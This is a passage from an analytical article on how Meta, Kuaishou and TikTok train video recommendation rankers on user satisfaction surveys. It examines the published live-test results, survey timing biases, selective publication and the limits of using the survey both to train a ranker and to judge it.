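where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The main ranker gives the preferred video a score of m⁺ and the other m⁻, while s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores from the survey route. Suppose the main ranker scores the satisfying video 0.5 and the unsatisfying one 0.6, while the survey route scores them 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is 0.77. It falls to 0.69 if the main ranker comes to favor the satisfying video by the same ratio of four to one, and keeps falling if the ratio grows further. Other parts of the training, based on behavior, pull against this. Giving the survey pairs more weight helped only up to a point, after which the ranker got worse even at predicting survey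 answers.

In Kuaishou's data, engagement and reported satisfaction also agreed on individual videos. People engaged more than their own average with videos they said they were satisfied with, and less with those they said they were dissatisfied with. Kuaishou shows the survey only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, which accounts for some of the extra viewing of satisfying videos. The rule can't explain why dissatisfied viewers watched less than usual, so that finding is more convincing.

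A follow-up study suggests that engagement and survey answers agree least when different kinds of engagement conflict, as when a viewer would probably finish one video but share another. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a ranker to estimate this conflict. Across 3 million samples, the estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the order implied by engagement and the order implied by the survey. Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because if half the signals favor each video, their average is halfway between the two, and there is a gap whichever one the survey favors. But the correlation would not be so high unless the survey usually agreed with engagement when the signals were nearly unanimous.

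TikTok has put more emphasis on avoiding bad experiences. Yu and colleagues describe one survey that asks whether people liked a video and another that asks whether it is suitable for TikTok. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" then gives a reason, such as that the video is violent, hateful or sexually suggestive. The model predicts the chance of each complaint, including "I don't like it", and adds each prediction to the ranking score with its own weight. The researchers say that the share of people who report liking videos correlates strongly with the number of daily users. They don't give the size of the correlation or say whether they measured it over time, across users or across experiments.

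### What the live tests found

| System | Test | Engagement | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest survey (Meta) | Over 10 million users | +5.2% | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% |
| Retentive Relevance (Meta) | 14 days | Like rate +0.17%, skip rate −0.19% | Not reported |
| SAQRec (Kuaishou) | 7 days, 10% of traffic | Watch time +0.12% | Not reported |
| EASQ (Kuaishou) | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic | Watch time +0.46% to +0.56% | "Satisfied" +0.53% to +0.93%, "dissatisfied" −0.65% to −1.13% |
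| USM (TikTok) | Length not given | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% | "Inappropriate" −2.06% |

The ranges for EASQ cover two parts of Kuaishou's service. EASQ and Meta's interest survey are the only ones with published results showing that general engagement and positive survey answers rose in the same test.

Meta's gain in engagement is about ten times Kuaishou's gain in watch time, but Meta doesn't define "total user engagement". If it includes likes and comments, the two figures aren't comparable. Meta also gives no margins of error and doesn't say how long the test lasted. If the rise in high ratings is a relative change, and high ratings are the ones Meta counted as matches, the share of videos that matched people's interests rose only from about 39% to 41%.

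In the Retentive Relevance test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% (95% confidence interval 0.004% to 0.056%). Complaints changed much more, with reported content falling by 1.4% and taps on "not interested" by 2.6%. The paper gives these changes in percentage points, but a fall of 2.6 points in such a rare action is implausible, so they are probably relative. It lists only statistically significant results, and time spent isn't among them.

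### Why engagement can rise too

Gains in both engagement and reported satisfaction mean that the old rankers had not been getting as much engagement as possible. If they had, learning from surveys could not have increased it.

One reason is that survey answers contain information about taste that also helps to predict behavior. Zhang and colleagues tested SAQRec on past data by having it rank 100 videos, one of which the person had clicked next. It ranked that video first 36.4% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the best method that ignored surveys. Simply adding people's survey history to three existing methods helped only two of them, raising one from 27.9% to 33.7% and the other from 29.4% to 30.5%.

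Rankers also tend to judge videos one at a time, whereas a platform's total watch time depends on how long people keep going. Suppose viewers watch one type of video for 30 seconds on average and have a 5% chance of closing the app after each one. They watch the other type for 27 seconds and have a 4% chance of leaving. The average session is then

seconds per video / chance of leaving after each video

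which is 600 seconds for the first type and 675 for the second. A ranker that compares watch time per video picks the first type. If people say they're more satisfied with the second, a ranker trained on surveys will pick that instead. Time per video falls by 10%, but total watch time rises by 12.5% because people watch 25 videos instead of 20.

The EASQ results fit this pattern. Watch time rose by 0.56% and the number of videos viewed by 0.63% in one part of Kuaishou, and by 0.46% and 0.84% in the other. The extra time came from people watching more videos, since watch time per video fell by about 0.1% and 0.4%.

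Shao and colleagues' offline tests are also consistent with it. They scored each ranker on how well it ordered videos by eight kinds of engagement, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. EASQ scored lower than a ranker trained on engagement alone for seven of the eight, including watch time (0.598 compared with 0.667). So training on surveys seems to have moved the order of videos away from the one that engagement would predict, while total engagement in the live test went up. The comparison is imperfect because EASQ's live test may have used a different baseline.

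SAQRec raised watch time per video by 0.51% but watch time per user by only 0.12%, which implies that people watched about 0.4% fewer videos, whereas the other feed got people to watch more. Without survey results from the SAQRec test, there is no way to tell which feed's gain in watch time did more for viewers.

The two goals may still conflict at higher survey weights, since a company can stop increasing the weight before engagement starts to fall.

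### When the survey appears

Kuaishou's minimum viewing time ensures that people have seen some of a video before they judge it, but it also excludes most of the videos they reject immediately, which can distort an A/B test. Suppose a feed shows someone 100 videos. They skip 50 at once and watch the other 50, of which 35 are satisfying. A survey of the videos they watched would give a satisfaction rate of 70%. Now suppose a new ranker replaces ten of the unsatisfying videos they watched with ten so bad that they skip them at once. They now watch 40 videos, and the satisfaction rate rises to 88%, although the feed is no better. Watch time would fall in this example, but it rose in Kuaishou's test, so this effect can't fully explain EASQ's result.

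The survey can also appear while the video is still playing. A viewer might say they're satisfied seven seconds into a video that promises an answer, and the model would learn to promote that video even if the answer never comes.

In its comparison of three questions, Meta avoided the first problem by showing surveys at random, even on videos people had skipped. This gives a fairer picture of the whole feed. But someone who skipped a video after one second can say little about its quality, so their answer may mostly repeat what the skip already indicated.

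Random or careless answers are a problem for any of these surveys. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some TikTok users may answer at random, and say they plan to work on this.

### The survey as target and yardstick

Kuaishou trained EASQ on answers to its satisfaction question and then used the same question to evaluate it. Meta did the same with its question about interests. If a ranker learns to pick videos that get good answers but aren't more valuable, this kind of test will still count as a success. The tests also compare answers from people who chose to respond, and neither company reports whether response rates changed.

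Measures that a model wasn't trained on are a better check. TikTok's survey model wasn't trained on reports or dislikes, so the falls in both suggest that its predictions reflect real annoyance. Complaints also fell in the Retentive Relevance test, but that is weaker evidence because the model's inputs included signs of negative feedback. Asking viewers a different question, or the same one a day later, would test whether they considered themselves better off. The published results for the five systems include no such test.

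Live results sometimes include no survey measure. Shao and colleagues used EASQ as the baseline for a seven-day live test of their own ranker and reported gains in nine measures, including a 0.22% rise in watch time. They call these "user satisfaction metrics", but all nine measure engagement or retention, so the live test can't confirm that viewers were more satisfied. On past data, their ranker did predict survey-based satisfaction better than EASQ.

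A week is also too short to measure the full effect of a ranking change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* reports that half of the long-run effect on daily users takes about a month to appear on social media. At that rate, a one-week test would capture roughly 16% of the effect. The final effect could be much larger than Kuaishou's figures, or it could fade or reverse.

### What companies choose to publish

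Employees of the platforms wrote or helped to write all of these accounts, and a company has little reason to describe a failed ranker. This matters for the claim that engagement and satisfaction rise together. Suppose a company tests many changes whose effects on the two follow bell curves centered on zero, with a correlation of r. The share that raises both is

1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π

If changes to a ranker have unrelated effects on engagement and satisfaction, a quarter of them raise both. If the correlation is −0.5, one in six does. A company that published only those changes would report nothing but joint gains, even if most of its changes raised one measure and lowered the other. The published tests therefore show that joint gains are possible, but not how common they are.

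Outsiders can't easily repeat the work either. Zhang and colleagues found no public dataset with both clicks and survey answers, so for their public test they used likes and "hate" taps in place of survey answers.

### Intending to return

The Retentive Relevance question has a different problem, because people may expect to return to something they don't value. Someone who opens the app every night out of habit, and wishes they didn't, could truthfully answer "very likely". The answers have a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time", so the two sets share about 40% of their variation. Where they differ, a ranker trained on intent would favor a video that people would come back for over one they thought was a better use of their time.

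For the same reason, it is hard to tell why "worth your time" answers didn't predict whether users returned the next day. The answers may be too noisy, or too similar from one video to the next, to be useful. But returning the next day may also depend more on habit than on whether yesterday's videos were worthwhile. In that case, the question that best predicts retention isn't necessarily the best measure of satisfaction, and choosing surveys by how well they predict retention would favor questions about habit. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that their results concern return over a short period and don't establish longer-run value to users.
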